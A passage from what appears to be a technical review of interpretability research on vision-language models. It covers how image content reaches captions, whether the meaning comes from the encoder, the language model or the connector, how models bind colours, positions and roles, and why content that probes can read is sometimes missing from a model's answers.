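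A second experiment gives better evidence of what the prompt's states contain. Kaduri and colleagues had the model answer new yes-or-no questions from those states alone, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy was 74% for the type of scene, but 57% for whether an object was present and 47% for both colours and counts. When they added the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention, accuracy rose to 80% for colours and 85% for counts. The prompt's states therefore carry the gist of a photograph, and the model gets most details from the image tokens.

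Image content reaches the caption mainly through the network's middle layers. When the network had access to the image only in layers 20–40, about a quarter of the total, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81.

### Models that use a single gate

Serra and colleagues found a very different route in Chameleon and Emu3, another model trained from scratch on text and images. In both models, a marker after the image collects information about the whole picture, though it contains no picture content of its own. The researchers blocked text positions from accessing either this marker or all the image tokens before it. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of MSCOCO photographs and accuracy on questions.

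| Model | Task | Normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Chameleon's captions depend almost entirely on the marker, whereas LLaVA's don't need it. Emu3 is in between, and when answering questions, it relies more on the image tokens than on the marker. LLaVA's accuracy of 0.00 is lower than a model would get by answering "yes" to everything, so the block must have disrupted its answers in some way beyond hiding the image.

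Serra and colleagues confirmed the marker's role with an interchange intervention. They copied the marker's state from a run on a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another, with the text "This animal is a". The first animal's name then became more likely than the second's in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but the same swap had no effect in LLaVA.

Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate arises from a combination of training from scratch on both images and text, learning to generate images, and using an image encoder that captures local appearance more than meaning. Learning to generate images is not enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U also do it and have no gate. The other two factors are hard to separate with only two gated models. The architecture doesn't make the gate necessary, though. When they fine-tuned a gated model with the marker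 hidden, it learned to send image content through other tokens and recovered most of its performance.

### What holds across models

Only two studies, one by Kaduri and colleagues and one by Serra and colleagues, tested these routes on ordinary captions, and the second also used questions. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested networks that described differences between images. The causal tracing studies all used questions, as did Neo and colleagues' knockout experiment and the test on Qwen2.5-Omni.

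The results agree best for models that join an image encoder to an existing language model. In these models, image content is spread over many visual tokens, the text after the image picks up some of it, and much of the transfer happens in the middle layers. The importance of the direct route varies more. It was negligible for Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, moderate for LLaVA's object names and large for InternVL2's descriptions. The task probably explains part of this variation. A question specifies which content is relevant, so the states at its words can take up that content before the answer begins. The states for "describe the image" are also fixed before the output begins, but they would have to hold every detail the model might mention for the direct route to be unnecessary.

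To change the colour of a plate in a LLaVA caption, one would therefore edit the visual tokens for the plate and the area around it. In Chameleon, one would instead edit the state at the marker after the image. Models with DeepStack may need edits at several layers.

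## Is the meaning learned from captions or inherited from the encoder and the language model?

When LLaVA mentions a plate, its ability to recognise plates could come from the image encoder's training on pictures, the language model's training on text, or the later caption training that joined the two. Researchers can separate these sources by freezing the encoder and the language model, so that caption training changes only the connector between them. Anything the connector did not learn must then come from the earlier training.

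The separation is cleanest when the connector is a single matrix $P$, which turns the encoder's vector $v$ into $Pv$. Applying a linear probe with weights $w$ to the result gives

$$w \cdot (Pv) = (P^{\top}w)\cdot v$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the encoder's vector. So if a linear probe can read something from a visual token as it enters the language model, another linear probe could have read it from the encoder. Training on captions can change which information such a connector passes on and where that information goes in the language model's input space, but it can't add a new visual distinction.

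### Captioning with one trained matrix

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) built captioners of this kind with a method they called LiMBeR. They connected several frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. For each encoder, they trained one matrix on captioned images from the web.

The encoders differed in how much their training relied on language. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of images, NF-ResNet by sorting images into categories, and CLIP by matching images with captions. The table gives CIDEr-D scores for captions of MSCOCO images and how often captions of animal photographs named the right animal. CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr, and its scores are rescaled here to match the earlier figures.

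| Frozen encoder | Caption score | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | 0.22 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 0.36 | 43% |
| BEIT, further trained on category labels | 0.51 | – |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 59% |

BEIT's lead over the random encoder shows that visual knowledge acquired without any text can reach a text-only language model through one matrix. (All the scores are lower than those of the recurrent captioners, partly because those had trained on MSCOCO's own style of caption.)

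The comparison between the two versions of BEIT is the most informative because they have the same architecture and number of visual tokens. Training on category labels more than doubled the score. Each label is only a category number, so the encoder learned which pictures people group under one noun without processing the noun itself. The other comparisons are less controlled because NF-ResNet supplied two visual tokens per image, CLIP 144 and BEIT 196.

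With plain BEIT, GPT-J often produced a related word, such as another vehicle for a bus. Merullo and colleagues measured how close each noun was to the right one in WordNet, a taxonomy of English words. By this measure, BEIT nearly matched or beat the other trained encoders in four of five groups of nouns, although it led to the exact noun less often. For the animal photographs, the animal GPT-J most often named by mistake with BEIT shared on average 62% of the right animal's listed properties, such as stripes or claws. The figure was 68% with NF-ResNet and 59% with CLIP. Merullo and colleagues conclude that all three encoders pass on visual properties about equally well, but that only the encoders trained with labels or captions reliably pass on categories.

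The result on properties seems to overstate how much BEIT conveys about the animals, because all the animals in the set are mammals, and even a wrong one picked at random would share many properties with the right one. When GPT-J answered questions about images after four worked examples, it got 31.7% right with BEIT's visual tokens and 37.0% with no image. BEIT's own representations were also part of the problem, since linear probes read fine-grained categories from them less well than from those of NF-ResNet or CLIP.

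Training more of the system on captions did not improve scores. Training NF-ResNet along with the matrix gave a score of 0.35, against 0.36 with the encoder frozen. A version that tuned CLIP and added trainable layers to GPT-J scored 0.48, below the frozen system's 0.55. Training was fairly short, at 15,000 steps, so these results don't rule out that captions would contribute more with longer training.

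### Neurons that turn images into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied the BEIT version of this captioner, whose encoder had never received text and whose language model had never received an image. They wanted to know whether the matrix or GPT-J translates the image into words.

They looked at the feed-forward steps in GPT-J's 28 layers, each of which contains 16,384 neurons. At position $i$, neuron $k$ has an activation $A_i^k$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w_k$ to the hidden state:

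$$m_i = \sum_k A_i^k\,w_k$$

To find the neurons behind a caption's first noun $c$, they scored each neuron at the visual tokens by

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z^k}$$

Here $Z^k$ is the neuron's value before its nonlinear function, and $y_c$ is the logit of the noun. If $Z^k$ is 2 and the logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of $Z^k$, the score is 0.6. The score roughly estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron were switched off.

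They then labelled each neuron by applying GPT-J's output table to $w_k$, which amounts to using the logit lens on a weight instead of a hidden state. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses, and its top words included "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. About half of the high-scoring neurons had readable labels, meaning at least seven of their top ten entries were English words of three or more letters.

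The labels fitted the images better than labels shuffled between images, but the way the neurons were selected partly guarantees this. A neuron gets a high score for "horse" if it raises the logit of "horse", and neurons that do so tend to have horse-related labels. Where the neurons respond is better evidence. For 12 kinds of MSCOCO objects, the patches that activated the selected neurons overlapped the object more than the patches that activated random neurons from the same layers.

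Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average and changed the meaning of the captions. Switching off as many random neurons in the same layers hardly changed the probability. The top neurons clearly matter for the noun, but they were selected for their estimated effect on that word, so they should be expected to affect it more than random neurons do. To show that the neurons represent horses in particular, one would switch off the top neurons for another object in the same picture and check that the model still produces "horse".

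Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that translation from vision to language happens inside the language model, GPT-J. Their main evidence is that the visual tokens entering GPT-J did not decode into relevant words. They took the five vocabulary entries nearest to each token and used CLIPScore, a measure based on CLIP, to score how well these entries fitted the image. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions.

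### Are visual tokens already word-like when they arrive?

That result does not hold for every encoder trained without text. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP, even at the language model's input. LatentLens alone does not explain the difference. In the OLMo-based models that Krojer and colleagues built, including the one with DINOv2, the embedding lens also made 34–62% of tokens interpretable from the input onwards, and this lens is close to what Schwettmann and colleagues used. The more complex connector is also an unlikely explanation, because replacing it with a single matrix made almost no difference in a test with CLIP. The remaining differences between the studies include the encoder, the language model and the scoring method.

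Both groups may be partly right. If BEIT's visual tokens also resemble middle-layer text states when they enter GPT-J, comparing them with input vectors could miss their content. GPT-J's neurons would still have to turn a state that resembles "horse" in the middle of a sentence into a prediction of "horse" as the next word. Running LatentLens on the BEIT captioner could test this.

Other researchers also disagree about the early layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) connected a frozen encoder to a frozen language model through a linear map and analysed the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many separate features. Features learned from text fitted the visual tokens only from the middle layers on. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this delay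 does not occur in all language models.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for a text concept in Gemma 3, then adjusted the pixels of an image until its representation pointed in the same direction as the vector. At layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities and seasons contained recognisable features of the concept. But Gemma 3's language model had already trained on images, so this is weak evidence about a model that has only processed text.

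In Krojer and colleagues' training records, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in the first two layers after 1,000 of 12,000 steps, but only 17% were in the deeper layers they sampled. By step 6,000, the figure was about 75% in both. The language model was frozen, so even the later gain in the deeper layers must have come from changes in the connector. Training on captions taught the connector to map visual information into a form the language model could already process.

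### Do vision and language models share a structure?

A single matrix could hardly connect the two models so well if they organised the world in unrelated ways. Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, tested for shared structure without a captioner. They took a language model's state $\ell$ for a noun in a caption, such as "cat", and trained a small recurrent probe to predict the vector $v$ that an object detector gives the matching part of the photograph. For the prediction $\hat v$, the loss was

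$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\hat v\cdot v}}{\sum_{v'}e^{\hat v\cdot v'}}$$

where the sum covers the right image vector and many wrong ones. Training covered 1,400 object categories. The test used 1,000 new pairs from 200 categories that the probe had not trained on.

With states from BERT, the nearest image patch was in the right category 88% of the time (6% by chance). Accuracy fell to 3% in a control task that paired each category's words with another category's images. A probe that had only memorised pairs would also have failed on the new categories in the main test, so the text and image spaces must share some structure. GloVe's fixed word vectors did almost as well as BERT, at 87%. Context mattered more for finding the exact patch, which was among the top five 36% of the time with BERT and 19% with GloVe.

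The detector, however, had been trained on labels for all 1,600 categories, including the 200 that were new to the probe, so its image vectors were already organised by noun. The result shows that text-only models encode a good deal about which nouns are alike, but it does not show that a vision model would learn the same grouping without labels.

The strongest version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared representation of the world as they improve. Their main test takes matching images and texts, finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours separately in a vision model and a language model, and calculates the share that the two lists have in common:

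$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. With $k=10$ and the original 1,024 pairs, the score was 0.135, compared with 0.01 by chance. With 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008, although two models of the same kind still scored 0.35–0.62. Both models may pick the same car from a small set because it is the only one available, but with millions of items, the vision model picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a text about the same make.

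The agreement stayed stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, so the two models do agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also ranked recent language models by reasoning benchmarks and found that better models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, though the trend partly continued when they used two older language benchmarks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores on other similarity measures rise when vectors are longer and when researchers report the best of many pairs of layers, even if the models have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing between images and texts many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. The apparent convergence in overall geometry then largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten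 neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone cannot establish what a state represents. For captioning, though, a connector may need little more than coarse agreement, because a caption has to distinguish plates from sandwiches but rarely one white plate from another.

### Leaving a concept out of the captions

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that no linear map can align vision and language. They proved that a matrix taking every concept's image vector to its word vector exists only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors. For example, if zebra equals horse plus stripes in the image vectors, it must also do so in the word vectors. They then tested 15,455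 analogies among 746 concepts. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time in text models but less than 45% in vision models.

The conclusion doesn't follow from this test, because such relations hold only approximately. In a vision model with 768 numbers per vector, some matrix would almost always fit all 746 concepts exactly. It matters more whether a matrix trained on some concepts works for others.

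Their second experiment tests this and comes closest to isolating what captions contribute. They trained one captioner on all the image–caption pairs and another without the pairs for a few concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. The encoder could already classify these objects. In the small version, a linear connector joined a frozen image classifier to a frozen GPT-2. The captioner named the objects in 84.0% of test images after full training, but in only 1.2% when those pairs were left out. More powerful connectors raised the latter figure to at most 2.2%.

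When concepts were filtered out of the training captions, a version of LLaVA with an encoder trained only on image categories named them 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% after full training. This setup also trained small additions to the language model. Some of the 21.5% may come from image-caption pairs that the filter missed. In an early run, it missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", and the model then named toothbrushes much more often. The captions seem to link a visual category to its name, and a few examples may be enough to create that link.

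LLaVA's mistakes suggest that much of the visual content reaches the language model without the object's name. For example, LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". As with BEIT, the language model received properties and a related category.

Gideoni and colleagues take the failure as evidence that the two spaces are misaligned, yet Ilharco and colleagues' probe worked on unfamiliar categories. The available answers may explain much of this discrepancy. Every candidate in Ilharco and colleagues' test came from an unfamiliar category, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' captioner could also produce a familiar word such as "giraffe". One could check this by comparing only the probabilities of the missing names. If "zebra" were more probable than "pizza" and "umbrella" for pictures of zebras, the connector would have generalised, but too weakly for the correct name to outrank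 the familiar words.

The opposite test would be to train a captioner with all its weights starting at random, using only images and captions. Anything it represented beyond what an untrained network does would have to come from caption training. *Show and Tell* doesn't qualify, because its encoder had already learned to classify photographs. This test would show what a network can learn from captions, but that may differ from what LLaVA learned from them.

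One could measure what captions contribute to a system like LLaVA by training four versions from the same pretrained parts. Training would update only the connector in two versions and the whole system in the other two. One version in each pair would be trained without captions about zebras, and the data would otherwise be the same. One would then compare how often each version names zebras and how well a probe detects zebras in the language model's later layers. If the probe worked equally well with and without zebra captions, but only the models trained on those captions wrote "zebra", the captions would have supplied the name for a category the system already distinguished. If zebra captions also improved the probe's performance, but only when the whole system was trained, they would have changed how the encoder or the language model represents zebras.

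## Does the network represent relations and which property belongs to which object?

Most of the evidence so far concerns single words, such as "plate" or "zebra". But "a red cube left of a blue ball" and "a blue cube left of a red ball" contain the same words and describe different scenes. A network that kept only a list of what is present, like the bags of objects that Madhyastha and colleagues gave their captioner, could not distinguish these scenes. It would also need what researchers call binding, which means representing which property belongs to which object and which object is on which side.

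A network can easily lose this information. Suppose it has one vector for each property and represents a scene by adding them up:

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{ball}}$$

The other scene gives the same sum, so no probe could tell the two apart. The network could avoid this by using a separate vector for every combination, such as "red cube", but eight colours and eight shapes would need 64 vectors. It could also distinguish the objects by their positions in the picture, which suits a grid of visual tokens.

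### Colours and shapes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding with two lists. The list $F$ records which properties occur anywhere in a scene, and $O$ records which combinations occur. For a representation $Z$, the binding information beyond the properties themselves is

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction works because anyone who knows the combinations also knows the properties. Huang and colleagues drew pictures that each contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, and probed the image encoder DINOv2. The table gives the share of this binding information that each probe recovered.

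| What the probe reads | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One summary vector for the picture | Linear | 0.8% |
| | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| | Deep network | 42.4% |
| The vectors of all patches | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can check whether "red" and "cube" belong together because it multiplies numbers in the vector with each other. A linear probe can only add the evidence for one to the evidence for the other. Someone who used only linear probes would have concluded that the summary vector contains almost no binding. Even the best probe recovered less than half, which suggests that captioners that use one vector per photograph, like *Show and Tell*, could have mixed up properties in crowded scenes.

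The 94.1% partly reflects how the probe works. It learns to select a patch, almost always one over the object in question, and reads the colour and shape there. The shapes didn't overlap, so their positions already separated them, as in the raw pixels. The result shows that DINOv2 does not mix information about neighbouring objects, but as Huang and colleagues note, it doesn't show that a model uses that information.

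Larger objects cover many patches, so a network also has to connect those patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that image encoders represent whether two patches belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal weakens as the patches get farther apart but does not fall to zero. It is also weaker for large objects, and it separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. An encoder may therefore be connecting nearby, similar patches more than whole objects, which would make it hard to tell apart two dogs side by side.

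Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, seems to encode colour and shape separately. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's internal states for single coloured shapes. If the codes are separate, the state for a red cube should partly resemble the state for a red ball. If every combination has its own code, it should resemble only the states for other red cubes. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first predicted pattern and 0.63 with the second. The second correlation is not evidence for combination codes, because the two predicted patterns are themselves correlated (at 0.63 with four colours and four shapes, for example).

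Separate codes make unfamiliar combinations easier to describe but objects easier to confuse. When Qwen2.5-VL was tasked with finding a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the colour or the letter. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained models to write the coordinates of objects one at a time, which removed the binding errors in their tests. In Molmo, which had already learned to point in this way, attention moved from object to object as the coordinates appeared. Copying the attention pattern for one object into the step for another changed which coordinates the model wrote.

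### Choosing the next object in a caption

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied binding with unfinished captions. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of two coloured shapes and the text "This is an image with a red square and a". To continue, the model has to work out which object the caption hasn't mentioned and then find that object's colour.

At the last word, the network's hidden state first reflects the missing object's location, most clearly around layer 19, and only later its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from runs on other pictures. Heads in layers 18–21 affected which location the model described, and heads in layers 21–27 affected which colour it retrieved from that location.

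They then tried to change the place without changing the object. In attention, every position has a key, a vector that other positions use to decide how strongly to read from it. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference $D$ between the keys at places $B$ and $A$ over many pictures. Since the objects varied, $D$ should contain the difference in place but not any particular colour or shape. They used it to exchange the two places:

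$$K_A' = K_A + D, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D$$

In pictures of four objects, the model now had to complete "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". When the exchange was made in layers 21–28, it gave the colour of the object at the other place, with success scores of 93–99% depending on the pair of places. Qwen2-VL seems to use an object's place to find its properties, keeping "red" and "square" together by reading both from the same part of the picture.

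The address works less well when objects share properties. In grids of 16 shapes, the model described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when colours and shapes were varied, but only 59% when the grid contained every combination of four colours and four shapes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the state at the last word with the average state for the same place in the varied grids, and accuracy rose to 70%. The replacement specifies which place to describe, so it should help regardless of what went wrong earlier. The remaining gap suggests that the model also makes errors when it reads the colour and shape from the right place.

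### Spatial order in the visual tokens

These addresses could come from the image encoder or from the language model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested which on five models in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or a column. For a row of red, green and blue, the prompt might be "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", and the answer is red.

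They first confirmed the two steps in Qwen2-VL-7B. In a second run, the model received a picture in other colours and a question about the right-hand square, which was black. Copying the last word's state from this run into the first had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20–22, it changed the answer to "blue", the colour of the right-hand square in the first picture, so the copied state encoded a position. From layer 23 on, the answer became "black", so the state encoded the colour itself.

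Next, they trained linear probes on the squares' visual tokens, as these enter the language model, to predict whether a square was first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. When applied to the empty background, their predictions formed vertical strips, with background tokens above and below the left square also classified as "first".

#### Swapping squares and swapping strips

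To test whether the model uses this information, Cui and colleagues took a second picture with the outer squares swapped, so that it showed blue, green and red. They replaced the left red square's tokens with those of the right red square in the second picture, and the right blue square's tokens with those of the left blue square. Each position kept its colour, but its tokens came from the opposite side. If the model takes the order from the tokens, it should now answer "blue" instead of "red".

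Swapping only the tokens over the squares did not reliably change the answer. Swapping the background strips as well changed it immediately, and in Qwen2-VL-7B this worked even as late as layer 24. The researchers conclude that information about order is spread over the background and that the tokens over the objects do not determine the answer alone.

The second swap changes much more of the picture than the first. In Qwen2-VL-7B, each square covers four of the 144 visual tokens and each strip covers 48, so the first swap changes eight tokens and the second changes 96, or two thirds of the picture. The squares' own tokens also contain their order, since probes can decode it from them. After the first swap, the squares and the background therefore carry conflicting information about the order, and the model mostly follows the background. Swapping only the background would show whether it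 is enough to change the model's answer.

The strips may also reflect each token's own location rather than the order of the squares. Gemma 3's encoder adds a code for each patch's coordinates before its first layer, and the strips are already present at that point. No patch has yet received information from any other, so a background token can't contain anything about the squares, and the probe must be decoding the token's own location. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder handles position differently, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

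Cui and colleagues separated location from order by shifting the row sideways, so that the same spot held the third square in some pictures and the first in others. A probe using only location could get at most about 83% right overall, because that spot had two possible answers. In Gemma, a probe trained on both layouts scored 81% at the start of the encoder and 99% by layer 10, so the encoder does work out the order. But location still matters, since a probe trained on one layout and tested on the other scored at most 10% in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL at the layers they report. Swaps between shifted pictures also changed the answers partly according to location and partly according to order.

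#### The language model's own mechanism

The second mechanism is in the language model. To isolate it, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60% (guessing would give 33%). Presumably the language model could still use the squares' positions in the sequence of tokens it receives. Swapping the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer, but only in layers 11–20. Under these conditions, the language model forms its own record of the squares' order in the squares' tokens, and this record reflects relative order almost exclusively.

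Cui and colleagues describe the encoder's information as dominant and the language model's as a backup, but this does not hold for every model and layout. In Pixtral-12B, even the strip swap worked only in layers 8–17, so the language model seems to compute the order itself. Pixtral also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly. In Gemma, swapping the encoder's output for columns of squares in the shifted layouts did not change the answer.

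#### Natural photographs

To test the idea on MSCOCO photographs, Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every visual token $e_t$:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \alpha_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's direction for a place such as "left", and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the edit. They report that this edit corrected up to 55% of wrong answers about which object was left of or above another. That figure comes from Qwen2-VL-2B with the best strength chosen separately for each question, which requires knowing the right answer. With one strength for all questions, the edit corrected 43% of Qwen's errors and 27% of Gemma's, while random directions corrected 13% and 8%.

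When they chose the edit's strength on some errors and tested it on others, the edit corrected 18 of Qwen's 52 errors and 15 of Gemma's 62. Random directions corrected 9 of Qwen's and 7 of Gemma's. On Gemma's 41 left-right errors, the edit corrected 9, only two more than random directions.

It is also unclear why the edit helps. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, so it does not increase the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions for left and right corrected errors about above and below almost as often as the directions for above and below did (33% against 35%). Cui and colleagues think this suggests a shared code for order, but the edit might instead make the model rely more on position in general.

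The evidence from the squares is stronger. It shows that the visual tokens contain information about position and that the model uses it to answer, but not that the tokens contain the relation "left of". The tokens come before the question, so the model can only work out which square is left of the green one after reading the prompt. It needs to store where things are, and can compare the positions later. This works for relations that follow from positions in the picture, but less well for depth. *CueClash* (2026) finds that leading models judge depth largely by position in the flat picture.

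### Verbs, roles and scene structure

The coordinates of two people don't show which one is pushing the other. Early probing studies suggested that models were poor at such relations. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (2021) tested whether models could tell that a sentence didn't match an image when its subject, verb or object was wrong. All the models had more trouble with verbs than with subjects or objects.

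Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022), in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, tested whether probes could recover the structure of a whole scene. They represented this structure as a tree that links the regions of an image in the same way as the grammar of its caption links the corresponding words. The probes could not recover the tree. But the tree depends on the caption, and another correct caption for the same image could give a different one. A model could represent who is holding what without organising the regions by the grammar of a particular caption.

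*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the result for verbs depended on the test. Four models of about 240 million parameters scored only 45–47% when judging whether a sentence matched an image. They accepted about 95% of the correct sentences but rejected only about a fifth of the wrong ones, so the low score largely reflects a tendency to answer "match". When the same models had to fill in a hidden verb, their first five guesses included the right one about 74% of the time.

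That result also needs a control, because hiding the whole image lowered the score by only about 13%. The models could therefore guess most of the verbs from the other words. For example, only a few verbs are likely in "A girl ___ on grass".

Reversing the roles removes this shortcut. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) made 192 pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, one pushing, feeding or otherwise acting on the other. Each person is the one acting in half of the pictures, equally often on the left and on the right. A model that relied only on the colours, the action and the sides would be right half the time.

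Eight recent open models named the acting person correctly in 99–100% of the pictures, after Abtahi and Maksud excluded chasing for four of the models. (InternVL3.5-8B was right about only one of the 16 chasing pictures, so it seems to have reversed the roles.) Current models can therefore bind a role to a person in simple pictures, but their answers don't show where or how they represent the role.

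### Are relations missing or just hard to decode?

Hidden-state methods still find relations less often than objects. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens recovered 77.1% of objects but only 18.9% of actions. The linear probes of Yoshida and colleagues read the colour of a node in a diagram from the image encoder, but not the properties of the arrow between two nodes. The difficulty varies by relation, though. For Qwen-VL-4B on artificial scenes, *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for colours, 51% for whether an arrow exists and 92% for an arrow's direction.

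The low scores for relations may mean that the hidden states contain little about them, but the methods would also give low scores for relations that the states do contain. iLens looks for one particular verb, so "grasping" counts as a miss if the label is "holding". Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for that verb in individual tokens covering the two objects, although a relation may depend on both objects together. If a model compares two places only when a sentence requires it, the visual tokens will not contain "left of" for a lens to find. The rate for actions also varies by model, and reached 50.4% on Show-o2-7B.

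Even a successful lens would not show which object is pushing and which is being pushed, because it could return "pushing" both for a picture of red pushing blue and for one of blue pushing red.

A test with captions could separate these explanations. It would use pairs of pictures like those of Abtahi and Maksud, with the two people in the same places and only the roles reversed. The network would receive each picture and continue a caption that starts "The person in red is". The correct continuation is "pushing" for one picture and "being pushed" for the other. The colours, the action and the text are the same, so the network can get both right only if its states carry the roles from the picture.

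On the same runs, one would apply a lens to each visual token and train two probes to predict who is acting. The first probe would be linear and read one token at a time. The second would read the tokens over both people together and could multiply their values, as the quadratic probe for colours and shapes does. Both should train on some actions, such as pushing and kicking, and be accurate on others, such as feeding, since a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising one posture. Both pictures in a pair would have to be in the training set or both in the test set, as they are for the relation probe in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026).

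If the captions are correct but the lens fails, the network represents and uses something that the lens does not detect. If the joint probe also succeeds where the single-token probe fails, the roles are probably spread over several tokens. If the captions are no better than chance and the joint probe fails too, the network probably does not represent the roles, provided that the same kind of probe can decode the shirt colours. If the captions are correct but both probes fail, even the joint probe was too weak or was applied to the wrong tokens.

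Swapping visual tokens between the two pictures could then show where the network represents who is pushing whom. One would copy tokens from the reversed picture into the original, first for the person in red, then for the person in blue, then for both, and finally for the whole picture. Copying the whole picture should always change "pushing" to "being pushed" in the caption, so this swap checks that the procedure works. If copying either person alone leaves the caption unchanged but copying both reverses it, a decoder that reads one token at a time would probably miss the relation. If only copying the whole picture reverses it, the background may also matter for roles. Repeating the swaps layer by layer would show when role information reaches the text. For LLaVA 1.5, the results of Wang and colleagues on relations suggest starting with layers 9–15.

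## Why is content that can be read from a layer sometimes missing from what the model says?

A network can give a wrong answer while one of its layers still contains the right one. In *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018) applied techniques previously used to detect meaning in the human brain to convolutional networks, the type that served as image encoders in the first captioners. When a network misclassified an image, they could still recover the correct class from its intermediate layers.

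In a vision-language model, the same mismatch appears when a probe correctly reads something from the hidden states but the model gets it wrong when asked. The model may not be using that content, in which case changing it would not change the answer. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's does not show why they differ. The content may get lost on the way to the output, arrive too late to affect the answer, or have less influence than an easier cue. The probe may also have computed something that the network never did.

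### Content that arrives late

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of images that differ in a count, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer to both images.

The researchers trained a separate MLP probe at each layer to read the count from the last position of the prompt. For 49.8% of the edited images where the model had given the familiar count, at least one intermediate layer had a probe that was over 90% accurate on held-out images and gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. This is a generous standard, since any one of many layers was enough.

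Next they tested whether the answer moved when the probe's reading did. For each pair, let $s$ be the probe's logit for the true count minus its logit for the familiar count, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own output. The edit changes them by

$$u = s^{\text{edited}} - s^{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad M = t^{\text{edited}} - t^{\text{ordinary}}$$

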